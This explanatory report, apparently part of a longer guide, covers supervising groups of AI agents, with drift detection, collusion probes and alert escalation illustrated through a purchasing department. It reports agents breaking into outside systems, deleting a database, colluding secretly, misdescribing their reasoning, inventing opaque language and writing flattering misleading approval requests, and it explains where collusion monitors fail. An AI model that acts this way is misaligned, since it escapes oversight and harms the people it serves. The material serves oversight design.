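*When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes two recent robotics studies that resemble the work on agents. Dahiya and colleagues (2022) worked out when a priority score for each robot can guide the operator, and Costen and colleagues (2024) had robots bid for a person's help. The main difference between software agents and the robots in these studies is that the agents can search for an answer and so stop needing help.

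### What people who run several agents do

Most people outside AI companies still run one coding agent at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined use of OpenAI's Codex in the week before 11 June 2026. About two-thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once, and most of the rest never had more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 11% ran just one agent at a time all week, and 29% had five or more working at once at some point.

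These figures record each person's peak and include overlaps of just over 30 seconds, so they overstate how many agents people usually supervise. Total running time gives a better idea. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. The heaviest users, at the 99th percentile, averaged about 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock or seven running for ten hours.

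Anthropic's staff rely on agents even more heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and concludes that human attention now limits what the agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one of that paper's main findings, that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

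That figure is weaker evidence of overload than it seems, because a session that an employee leaves open over lunch also counts as waiting. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm. In the purchasing department, the harm comes from the delayed order, so an agent with nothing urgent to do can wait all afternoon.

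The amount of text agents produce is harder to dismiss. According to Hochstein, the study estimates that reading one week of a person's agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading would get through less than a tenth of that output.

Agents are also bad at saying which requests are urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. This makes PCP harder to use in practice, because it requires an estimate of how much harm each delay would do. The manufacturer could calculate urgency from the delivery date and the value of the order instead of asking the agent.

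Employees have responded by managing their agents more actively. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Some employees have built an agent that sorts requests from other agents, which is a step towards the central queue that Wang, Liu and Wang recommend. But someone has to check this agent too, since a question it wrongly ranks last may get no answer.

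### Davenport's proposal to outlaw large swarms

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote an early book on AI agents, thinks swarms of agents are already too large. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that agents behave well only with a human in the loop, and that this is possible with "perhaps fewer than ten" of them. He thinks that not even a group of people could keep track of more agents than that, and that the law should therefore ban large swarms.

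The essay's evidence is a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents entered outside systems. The essay also cites a Google DeepMind article that calls ease of monitoring the most critical factor in whether a community can govern itself. The DeepMind researchers expect agents to monitor each other but admit that nobody has yet worked out how. Davenport concludes that humans must do the monitoring.

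There is good reason to worry about group size in particular, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could influence each other, and forty form 780.

But Davenport gives no calculation for the figure of ten, and the right number depends on what keeping track means. If it means reading everything, ten is probably too many, judging by the volume of text at Anthropic. If it means answering questions, the limit depends on how often agents ask. A purchasing supervisor who wants to be busy no more than 75% of the time could handle 20 agents that ask three questions a day, or ten that ask six. It would therefore make more sense to limit the supervisor's workload than the number of agents.

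A legal limit would also be hard to define. A company could divide 10,000 agents into 1,000 groups of ten that share files, and the roughly 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident were supposed to be working separately. Using few agents doesn't guarantee safety either, since a single agent deleted the PocketOS database. A strict ban would have ruled out OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, even though a proof checker could verify the result however many agents contributed.

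That last example points to the main alternative, supervising outcomes and exceptions. People already tend to work this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Johnston and colleagues describe Codex users who hand out several tasks, follow their progress and step in when an agent needs help. These findings show that people can get useful work from agents without following every step, but not that the approach is safe.

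There is also some evidence that a partial human review can be almost as informative as a full one. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave each of up to 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. A language model rated every paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Adding human judgements on three of these aspects predicted the scores almost as well as adding them on all ten.

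Human judgement was most valuable on aspects where the model's ratings failed to track it and where the difference affected the final score. A constant bias did little harm because software could correct for it. If a purchasing agent always expects deliveries two days too early, the manufacturer can add two days automatically and save the supervisors' time for estimates that are wrong in unpredictable ways.

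The study supports supervising agents by exception only indirectly. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, and warn that the error figures are probably optimistic. Predicting an average score is also easier than catching one ruinous contract among thousands of good ones.

The purchasing supervisors could review total spending, prices compared with the market, and late deliveries every afternoon, while they can still cancel the day's orders. Irreversible contracts would go through approval gates instead. This would take far less time than following forty agents, but the review would only catch problems that show up in the figures. A price that several suppliers' agents have agreed on among themselves can look like an ordinary market price.

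## Detecting drift and collusion in a group of agents

Suppose the price the purchasing agents pay for steel rises by 6% in three months. Each agent compared several quotes and took the lowest, and each supplier's agent gave a plausible reason for its price, so a supervisor who read any one negotiation would find nothing wrong. If the suppliers' agents have stopped undercutting each other, a monitor can detect it only by looking at how quotes move together across the whole group.

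Testing agents one at a time won't reveal such patterns in advance. Baronchelli's *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) describes some of the evidence. In one experiment with language-model agents, the group developed a bias that its individual members did not have. In another, changing the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create one or reverse it. A manufacturer that tests a single purchasing agent, or even five together, may therefore learn little about how forty will behave.

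### Kinds of drift and coordination

Agents drift when they gradually depart from what people set them up to do. Drift can affect the task, the standards they apply to it, or the language they use. Agents coordinate when they fit their actions to each other's, and coordination becomes collusion when it works against the people they serve or against third parties.

| Pattern | Example in the purchasing department |
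|---|---|
| Drift in task | Agents that should buy what the factory needs spend more and more effort on winning large discounts |
| Drift in standards | Agents skip the required third quote slightly more often each week |
| Drift in language | Agents start to call an unchecked offer "cold steel", and the supervisors don't know what it means |
| Open coordination | Agents agree in their shared chat to combine their orders |
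| Tacit coordination | Suppliers' agents match each other's price rises without ever discussing them |
| Secret collusion | Two purchasing agents privately agree to favour one supplier and give the supervisor other reasons |

Open coordination is often useful, and it is the easiest pattern to check because the agents write it down. It becomes a problem when they organise something that nobody asked for. Agents can coordinate through shared files as well as messages, so a monitor has to cover both. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) tests both routes with 13 models, because the agents in the July 2026 incident coordinated without a messaging tool.

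The other patterns leave less direct evidence. A monitor looks for drift by comparing agents' current behavior with their past behavior, and for tacit coordination by comparing prices with those a competitive market would produce. Secret collusion may leave no evidence in the text, and some researchers look for it inside the models.

### Detecting slow change with a cumulative sum

An alert that triggers when a daily figure passes a set limit works for sudden changes but is slow to detect small ones that persist. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations and signals drift when their total is too large to be likely by chance.

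The purchasing agents place 500 orders a day and should get three quotes for each. In a month that the supervisors checked carefully, the agents skipped the third quote on 20 orders a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The manufacturer wants to know if that average rises to 24. Each day, the monitor calculates

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's count − baseline − allowance).

The baseline is 20. The allowance is usually half the rise the test should detect, so here it is 2. The sum therefore tends to fall by 2 on a normal day, but it never goes below zero. If the true average rises to 24, the sum tends to grow by 2 a day. The monitor raises an alert when the sum passes a threshold, here 16.

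| Day | Orders without a third quote | Count minus 22 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 25 | +3 | 4 |
| 5 | 22 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 26 | +4 | 8 |
| 7 | 24 | +2 | 10 |
| 8 | 27 | +5 | 15 |
| 9 | 25 | +3 | 18 |

The alert comes on day nine, although no single day looks alarming. Even the highest count, 27, is less than two standard deviations above the baseline.

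A lower threshold gives a faster alert but more false alarms. The figures below are approximate and assume the days are independent and the counts follow a bell curve.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the true average rises to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 working days | 4 days |
| 16 | 340 working days | 8 days |
| 20 | 930 working days | 10 days |

By comparison, a rule that alerts when a single day's count exceeds 32 would give a false alarm about once every 740 working days, but would take about 44 days on average to detect the same rise.

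If the manufacturer recalculates the baseline every month from the month before, the baseline absorbs slow drift and the sum may never reach the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, but someone has to update it when the work changes for a good reason, such as when a supplier closes and some parts have only two sources left.

One sum for the whole department is often enough. It responds the same way whether all 40 agents slip a little or one agent starts to skip the third quote on about a third of its orders, and the order records then show which happened. If the manufacturer instead kept a separate sum for 12 measures on each of its 40 agents, it would have 480 sums. With a false alarm from each one every 340 days, the supervisors would get about 1.4 false alarms a day.

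### Rath's simulation of drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) is the source of the best-known figures on drift in groups of agents. It proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, such as which tools agents choose, how many messages a handover takes and how often people have to correct the agents. Each measure runs from 0 to 1 (perfectly stable). The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and a monitor reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

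According to Rath, drift reduces task success from 87.3% to 50.6% (a relative fall of 42%) and raises human interventions from 0.31 to 0.98 per task (3.2-fold). These are projections from a simulation of 847 workflows, not measurements of agents at work. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath compares workflows with low and high index scores, and human intervention is one of the index's 12 measures. The figures are not a sound basis for predicting how many supervisors a real department will need.

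The index can miss a large change in a single measure. For example, the measure of how consistently agents choose their tools has a weight of about 0.083. If it fell from 1 to 0 while everything else stayed the same, an index of 0.94 would fall only to about 0.86, well above the alert level. This could happen if a purchasing agent suddenly stopped using the supplier database. A few separate measures, each with its own cumulative sum, would be more likely to catch the change.

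The orchestrator can carry out one of Rath's remedies without a person. It sends less work to agents that have drifted, clears their accumulated context and restarts them from their original instructions. In the simulation, this reduced drift by 63%. A manufacturer that tries it should save the transcripts first, because a restart may erase the explanation of what went wrong.

### Drift in language

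Observed cases of drift are less regular than the simulation. In 2026 Emergence, a New York company, placed ten identical agents in each of eight simulated worlds for 16 days, with more than 120 tools and access to real news. Seven worlds each ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture. Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that researchers soon could not understand many of the messages. The share they could not understand approached 55% in the world run by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50% with GPT-5.5, and exceeded 40% with Claude Opus 4.8. It reached 20% with DeepSeek v4 Pro and stayed below 5% almost throughout with Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5.

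Some of the new terms were practical. GPT agents used "clean null" for the verified absence of a signal, and agents in the mixed world used "cold read" 1,472 times for an independent check that settles a dispute. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that Mistral's agents repeated "the ledger remembers" about 5,000 times to warn each other that past behaviour would count against them. Yet Mistral's world was one of the easiest to follow. The amount of slang is a poor measure of how well people can still understand the agents, so a monitor should test understanding directly by giving a human reader a sample of messages.

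The headlines overstated the evidence. Baronchelli points out that Emergence ran each world only once and did not show that agents hid anything deliberately. Some messages were merely compressed, others relied on shared metaphors, and some used jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. A supervisor can ask an agent to explain a compressed message and compare the explanation with what the agents then did. Such jargon is worse in one respect, because other agents may act on it even though there is nothing to explain.

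*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), a much larger study that Baronchelli co-wrote, suggests what to look for. It tracked new names through about 2.6 million messages from nearly 45,000 agents or accounts in simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Those that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. In one town, the agents coined a burst of names after they tried to write outside their simulation.

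That was a single case, and the burst came after the attempt, so such bursts may not give early warning. But the case suggests that a monitor should track how quickly names spread as well as count new ones. The study also found that separate populations settled on different conventions, so a glossary that supervisors compile for one group of agents may be wrong for the next.

Designers can also cause drift in language by accident. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency in which each knew only part of the situation and had a limited budget for messages. Agents that ran on capable models and could review their performance afterwards developed non-English codes that people could not read. New agents could learn these codes, and in some cases so could models too weak to invent them. A manufacturer that limits message length to save money should check that its supervisors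 can still read the messages.

### Drift in task and in standards

Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude agents run a small shop, is a clear case of agents drifting from their task. In the first phase, a single agent, Claudius, ran the shop, and the business did badly. Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. The Decoder reports that the two agents spent nights discussing "eternal transcendence" and "infinite perfection" instead of sales strategy.

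The agents' talk about transcendence probably did little damage, since talking doesn't by itself place stock orders. Software can easily detect this kind of drift by looking for long exchanges that lead to no order, price change or reply to a customer. It is more worrying that the supervising agent took part. People can't rely on an orchestrator to report drift in a conversation it has joined, so the monitor should be separate from both agents.

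The chief executive also seemed lenient. It approved Claudius's requests for special deals eight times as often as it refused them, but the requests may have been reasonable, and direct discounts fell by about 80% in this phase.

The evidence for drift in standards is weaker. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes an earlier 15-day run by Emergence, uses the term "normative drift". Shaastra, an Indian science magazine, reports that Claude agents in Emergence's simulations stayed honest when they were only with each other but behaved differently in a world with other models. The suggested explanation is peer pressure. A few simulations aren't enough to establish that, but the purchasing agents regularly deal with suppliers' agents built on models that the manufacturer didn't choose, so it would be sensible to compare how often they bend a rule after contact with different suppliers.

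### Prices that rise without an agreement

The steel suppliers in the opening example could also be coordinating tacitly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude.

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging any messages, because undercutting a rival raises profit only briefly. Suppose two suppliers each produce steel for $900 a tonne and sell it for $1,000. The manufacturer buys 100 tonnes a week, and each supplies half and earns $5,000. If one charges slightly less, it wins the whole order and earns almost $10,000 that week. The other then cuts its price too, and competition pushes both profits to about zero.

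Let *δ* be what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to a supplier today. Keeping the price high forever is worth 5,000 / (1 − *δ*), and undercutting is worth about 10,000. Each supplier therefore does better by keeping the price high if *δ* is at least 1/2. With *n* suppliers, each gets only 1/*n* of the profit, and the condition becomes

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For ten suppliers, *δ* must be at least 0.9. Most businesses value next week's dollar at well over 90 cents, so impatience alone rarely prevents this kind of coordination. In practice, coordination also requires suppliers to notice a price cut quickly and respond to it, which software does well.

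Language-model agents have set prices above the competitive level in experiments. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices in simulated markets with two or three sellers. They also checked whether each model's written reasoning accurately reported its intentions and whether the factors it described drove its prices. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate but misdescribed how it arrived at its prices. The model that described its pricing most faithfully still kept prices above the competitive level in both two-seller and three-seller markets.

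Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion. The manufacturer can't read the reasoning of its suppliers' agents anyway, because it sees only their quotes.

Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than these experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research that collusion is also harder with more sellers. The same review cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations that used older pricing software. Margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted the software, but not when only one did.

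A steady 6% rise in the price of steel does not by itself prove collusion, because ore or energy may cost more. The manufacturer could run a cumulative sum on the gap between the price it pays and an index of the suppliers' costs. If the sum passes its threshold, a supervisor could request a quote from a supplier outside the usual group. A much lower quote would suggest that the usual suppliers have stopped competing, although the new supplier could also be offering lower quality or a one-off discount to win a customer.

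### Looking for collusion inside the models

Agents that collude secretly may never write anything suspicious where a monitor can read it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (first published in April 2026), Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues instead examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They train a probe, a small classifier, to give each agent a suspicion score based on its activations, then combine the scores for the whole group.

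It is not obvious how to combine the agents' scores. Among 40 agents there are about 1.1 trillion possible groups of two or more colluders. Suppose honest agents have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If two agents score 4, the highest score stands out, but the average for all 40 rises by only 0.2, which could easily be chance. If twenty agents each score 1 point higher than usual, the highest score typically rises only from about 2.2 to 2.9, but the average rises by 0.5, more than three times its standard deviation. The highest score is therefore the better measure in the first case, and the average is better in the second. Rose and colleagues likewise found no method that was best on every task.

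The probes were trained on committee discussions and tested on other tasks, including a blackjack game in which colluding agents signalled covertly. Results are given as AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random colluding case higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the blackjack game, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and was given some examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. Reporting only the best method for each model favours the probes somewhat, because a manufacturer would have to choose a method before knowing which was best.

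The agents in those tests had instructions to collude. The probes transferred only partly to environments where agents colluded without instructions. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so someone reading the transcripts would also have done badly at detecting it.

### Honest groups that look like colluding ones

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) show that even the good results may mean less than they seem to. They built a benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In a typical discussion, three to eight agents talk for four rounds and then vote between two options, one of which the evidence supports. At some point, one or more agents receive a private instruction to steer the group towards the other option. If two or more receive it, they also get a private channel. The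 monitor can see the public messages and the agents' activations, but not the instruction or the private channel.

The benchmark also contains honest groups that resemble colluding ones. In some, agents coordinate through a private channel for a legitimate reason. In others, agents openly state a preference, or costs openly push the group towards the worse option. The most revealing groups contain agents that receive the same instruction to collude but refuse.

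Rose and colleagues' published probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another type of monitor, which detects abnormal internal states, flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' context. The probe had mostly learned to recognise the text that the agents had been given, including a note telling the refusers that they had declined.

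Timing can also inflate a monitor's score. A rule that checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detects nothing before the vote, when a person could still step in. Comparisons with monitors that read text can be unfair, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the option in public before the vote. The best monitor Mohsin and Rahman could build to read public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

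They also tested whether a probe could detect the decision to collude by giving agents identical prompts and letting each choose. A probe trained on those choices had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, and caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the researchers had trained the collusive goal into the models' weights, AUROC rose to 0.995, although the probes may have partly detected traces of that training.

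With 500 honest discussions a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means five false alarms a day. The rate may be higher in practice, because Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set to give 1% no longer did so when the prompts were worded differently. A monitor that misses more than half of all attempts also can't replace other checks.

A probe that recognises instructions is still useful. If an agent in the purchasing department is told to secretly favour a supplier, its supervisors should want to know who sent the instruction, even if the agent refused. They would be wrong, though, to treat the alarm as proof that the agent colluded. Only someone who runs a model can read its activations, so a manufacturer that rents a closed model would need the model's developer to run the probe, and neither of them could examine a supplier's agents.

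### When agents report each other

Agents in the group may notice misconduct that no outside monitor can see. In the two tests described earlier, leading models reported a teammate that openly invited them to join in cheating, but many models rarely mentioned one that cheated without inviting them. Both tests used a single cheating teammate, which is easier to resist than a group.

Baronchelli describes a harder case from the July 2026 incident. Investigators found agents that recognised a group project as wrong and outside their task but joined it because helping the group seemed useful.

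More witnesses may not help much either. If five agents see the misconduct and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 67%. But five copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to react the same way, so the chance could be close to 20%. Using several models would make the agents' reactions more independent, although the Emergence simulations suggest that mixing models can lower standards. The manufacturer could test this by having a scripted agent falsify a quote in front of five others and recording whether any of them tells a supervisor.

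### Which signals need a person, and how soon

A signal justifies an urgent alert if it has few innocent explanations and the harm could be done before the next routine review. If a signal is real but ambiguous, a person should read a sample of transcripts. If it is harmless alone and common in honest groups, a log entry is enough.

| Signal | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate through a route that nobody set up, such as the unsanctioned message board in July 2026 | Urgent alert | The existing monitors may not cover it |
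| Several agents try to reach a system outside their task | Urgent alert | Damage can be quick and irreversible |
| An agent reports a falsified record and names the file | Urgent alert | A supervisor can check it in minutes |
| A collusion probe raises an alarm without other evidence | Hold pending contracts and read a sample | The agent may have refused to collude |
| The sum of skipped quotes passes its threshold | Read a sample the same day | The change is probably real, but the cause is unknown |
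| Steel prices stay high while suppliers' costs fall | Read a sample and request an outside quote | Each negotiation may look normal |
| Human readers understand fewer messages than last month | Read a sample and ask the agents to define their terms | Other checks depend on readable messages |
| A new term appears, or agents chat off-task without acting | Log entry | Both are common and usually harmless |

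Where the sample comes from matters as much as its size. If 2% of transcripts show the problem, a supervisor who reads 50 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and needs to read about 150 for a 95% chance. But when the alert is about skipped quotes, the supervisor can go straight to the 25 orders from day nine that had no quote.

Log entries take up no supervisor time, but a monitor can still count them. Two new terms a week would need only a log entry. If fifteen spread through the department in one afternoon, a supervisor should read the messages that contain them. The matter is urgent if the agents are also trying to reach an outside system.

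## How an alert reaches a person and what happens if nobody answers

If a manufacturer's purchasing agents try to log in to a supplier's internal system at night, an alert sent to an inbox that nobody checks until morning will come too late. The manufacturer has to choose a channel for each kind of message, name someone who must respond by a certain time, and decide what the agents do if that person doesn't.

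### Matching the channel to the urgency

The right channel for an alert depends mainly on how soon the harm becomes irreversible and whether the agents have other work to do while they wait.

| Channel | When it fits | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Page to a phone | Harm is under way or close, and a person can stop it | Several agents try to enter a supplier's internal system |
| Paused approval request | The next step is irreversible but can wait | An agent wants to sign a three-year contract |
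| Question answered while work continues | The agent lacks a fact but has other work | An agent doesn't know the delivery site, and compares suppliers' prices until it hears |
| Ticket | Somebody must act within days | A supplier has closed, so the rule about three quotes needs an exception for some parts |
| Periodic digest | No single item needs action, but the total might | Spending, prices and late deliveries, every day at five |

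Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for the engineers who run its online services, sorts alerts into pages, tickets and emails. It describes how the team behind Bigtable, a storage service, got so many email alerts and pages that it often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the email alerts, temporarily relaxed its performance target, and used the time it saved to fix the underlying faults. An email to a group also leaves it unclear who should act, so a ticket assigned to one supervisor is usually better.

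An unanswered question sometimes has to move to a more urgent channel as its deadline approaches. The question about the delivery site can wait while the agent compares prices. But if the order must go out at four and nobody has answered by half past three, the software should send it again as a page.

### Who responds, and how fast

An on-call rota names the person who must respond at any given time. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for the most time-critical services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. These times depend on how long the service can be down. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so if it fails and the engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, it has already missed its availability target.

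The manufacturer can work back from its own deadlines in the same way. Suppose an alert concerns a suspicious order that a supervisor can cancel until 6:00. If the review takes ten minutes and the cancellation five, somebody must start by 5:45. The first supervisor has ten minutes to acknowledge the page by confirming that they are dealing with it. If they don't, the page goes to the second supervisor, who also has ten minutes. The software must therefore send the first page by 5:25, and an alert at 5:40 should go to both supervisors at once.

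Many Google teams have a second responder of this kind, and related teams sometimes cover for each other, as the metals and packaging supervisors could. If each supervisor misses 10% of pages and the misses are independent, both will miss the same page only 1% of the time. But the misses may not be independent, since both supervisors may well be in the same meeting, so the last step has to be a default that works without either of them.

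Covering nights takes more people. Google calculates that a single-site team needs at least eight engineers if two are on call at a time and each spends no more than 25% of their time on call. The manufacturer has only two supervisors, so its agents must either stop placing orders overnight or have a default action that is safe until morning.

Google wants people paged only for new problems that require urgent action and some thought. If the response is always the same, software should carry it out. Google also advises against alerting people merely because something looks odd, except in narrow security checks. By that standard, a collusion probe's alarm shouldn't by itself wake anyone while the contracts concerned are on hold.

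Alerts with the same cause should arrive as one. If a supplier's website fails, forty agents may each report it, but the supervisor needs a single message that lists them.

### Severity levels and alert rates

Chemical plants assign severity levels to their alarms, and the industry has published targets for how many alarms an operator should get. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a UK-based association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets.

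| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an "alarm flood", such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |
| Mix of severity levels | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Many more high |

The average of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. The monitor with 209 alerts a day would send each purchasing supervisor 2.2 alerts in ten minutes, which is poor. Anthropic's two-stage filter, with 48 alerts a day, would reduce this to 0.5.

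On the recommended mix, those 48 alerts would be about 38 low, seven medium and two or three high. A high alert could page someone, a medium one could be reviewed the same day, and a low one could become a ticket or a line in the digest. Fixed rules, not the agents, should set the level based on the size of the possible loss and the time left to prevent it. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that if far more than 5% of alerts are high, either the plant is very unsafe or the levels are wrong.

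These targets are rules of thumb, based largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote them, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. In an experiment described in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, professional operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes, which leaves 20 seconds for each. Operators can evidently cope with bursts well above the recommended average. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its figures suit large plants with a central control room and need adjusting for other workplaces.

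Google's limit is two incidents per 12-hour shift, whereas one alarm every ten minutes would add up to 72. Google's limit is lower because it allows about six hours per incident for the engineer to respond, find the cause, fix it and write a report. If each high alert in the purchasing department needed that much work, two or three a day would take up most of the supervisors' 16 working hours. The manufacturer should therefore allow time for the investigation as well as the first response.

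### Choosing what happens after silence

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, treats an approval request with no time limit as a design mistake because the agent may wait forever. It recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, or applying a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking suits a deletion or a large payment, but the agent's developer can choose other defaults.

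| Default | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A routine order for parts the factory needs tomorrow | The order is wrong and goes ahead |
| Continue only reversible work | Doubts about a supplier, while agents collect quotes and place orders they can cancel | Nobody cancels in time |
| Pause | A three-year contract | An offer lapses, or other agents get stuck |
| Shut down | Agents that use a message route nobody set up | Useful work stops and evidence may disappear |

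The cost rule for asking a person also helps to choose between continuing and pausing. As before, *e* is the chance of an error and *W* its cost, and *h* is the cost of each hour of delay. If a person would catch the error, pausing is better than continuing as long as the answer comes within

*eW* / *h* hours.

For an ordinary order with a 5% chance of error, a loss of $400 if it is wrong and a delay cost of $10 an hour, waiting for an answer is worthwhile for up to two hours. If the agent asks at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the supervisor returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the wait costs $640 and avoids an expected loss of $20. For a contract that could lose $100,000, with the same chance of error and cost of delay, the limit is 500 hours, so the agent can wait until Monday.

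Continuing only reversible work is often a good compromise for a group of agents. But if both supervisors go home at half past five, the ordering software should stop accepting cancellable orders early enough for one of them to review the last orders before leaving.

Pausing does the most harm in the middle of a job. Suppose an agent cancels an order with one steel supplier and then stops to ask whether it may order from another. If nobody answers, the factory has no steel on the way, which is worse than buying from either supplier. The agent should ask before it cancels anything, and if it has to pause later, it should first complete or undo the step in progress.

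One paused agent can also hold up others or cause a deadlock. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends a time limit on waiting, after which software reassigns the task, notifies a person, or does both. AWS also warns that AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, ends a session after 15 minutes if the program waits for a reviewer in a way that stops it from answering health checks.

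A shutdown makes sense when the agents' conduct is in doubt, since the milder defaults may rely on the agents to judge which actions are reversible. The software that shuts the agents down should be outside their control and should save their messages first. The shutdown also needs a plan for deliveries already on the way, because stopping an agent doesn't cancel its orders.

The manufacturer can combine these defaults in a timed sequence. For an alert that several agents have accepted the same suspicious surcharge, it might be:

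1. At once, the software holds orders with that surcharge and pages the supervisor for metals.
2. After 5 minutes without an acknowledgement, it pages the supervisor for packaging.
3. After 15 minutes, it pages the production manager and accepts only orders that a person will have time to cancel.
4. After an hour, it stops all new orders except those on a short list of parts the factory can't run without.

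The exceptions in the last step need a spending limit, or an agent could use them to get around the stop.

### What the message should contain

A person who gets a request out of context needs to know what to decide, by when, on what evidence and with what options. The message should also give the effect of silence and link to the original records. A good request about the three-year steel contract might read:

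> We need a decision by 4:30 pm today on whether to sign a three-year steel contract with Supplier B. Agents may sign for one year at most. The contract would save about $2,000, but if steel prices fall, we could lose about $100,000 because clause 14 gives us no way to leave early. We could sign, ask again for a one-year contract (the supplier has refused once), or let the offer lapse. If nobody answers by 4:30, the offer lapses and we keep buying on our current terms. We haven't checked whether Supplier B can deliver in January. The original offer, full negotiation and current contract are linked.

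A bad one might read:

> Great news! I've negotiated excellent terms for steel, with significant savings. All checks are complete. OK to proceed?

The bad message leaves out the length of the contract, which is the only reason the agent had to ask, even though every sentence in it could be true.

According to AWS, a request that shows only the proposed action gives the reviewer too little information, while raw logs are too long. AWS recommends highlighting the main factors in the decision and making the full record available on the screen where the reviewer approves or refuses the request.

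The options must also make clear how much an approval covers, because "approve this order" is a much smaller decision than "approve all orders like this". AWS accepts lasting approvals for routine work if each covers a specific command or resource and a person can revoke it, but advises against approvals that cover a whole type of operation without limits.

The facts in an approval request shouldn't all come from the agent making it. If that agent has misread a three-year contract as a one-year contract, its summary will repeat the mistake, even if the summary is honest. Software can copy the price and contract length from the supplier's document and show them beside the agent's summary. If a second agent has to extract them, it should read the original document, not the first agent's notes. A difference between the two versions is a good reason to contact a person.

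Text from outside can also mislead an agent about how serious its request is. A supplier's message might describe a new penalty clause as a standard term that needs no review. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to determine an action's final risk level, with a language model's assessment as an extra input at most.

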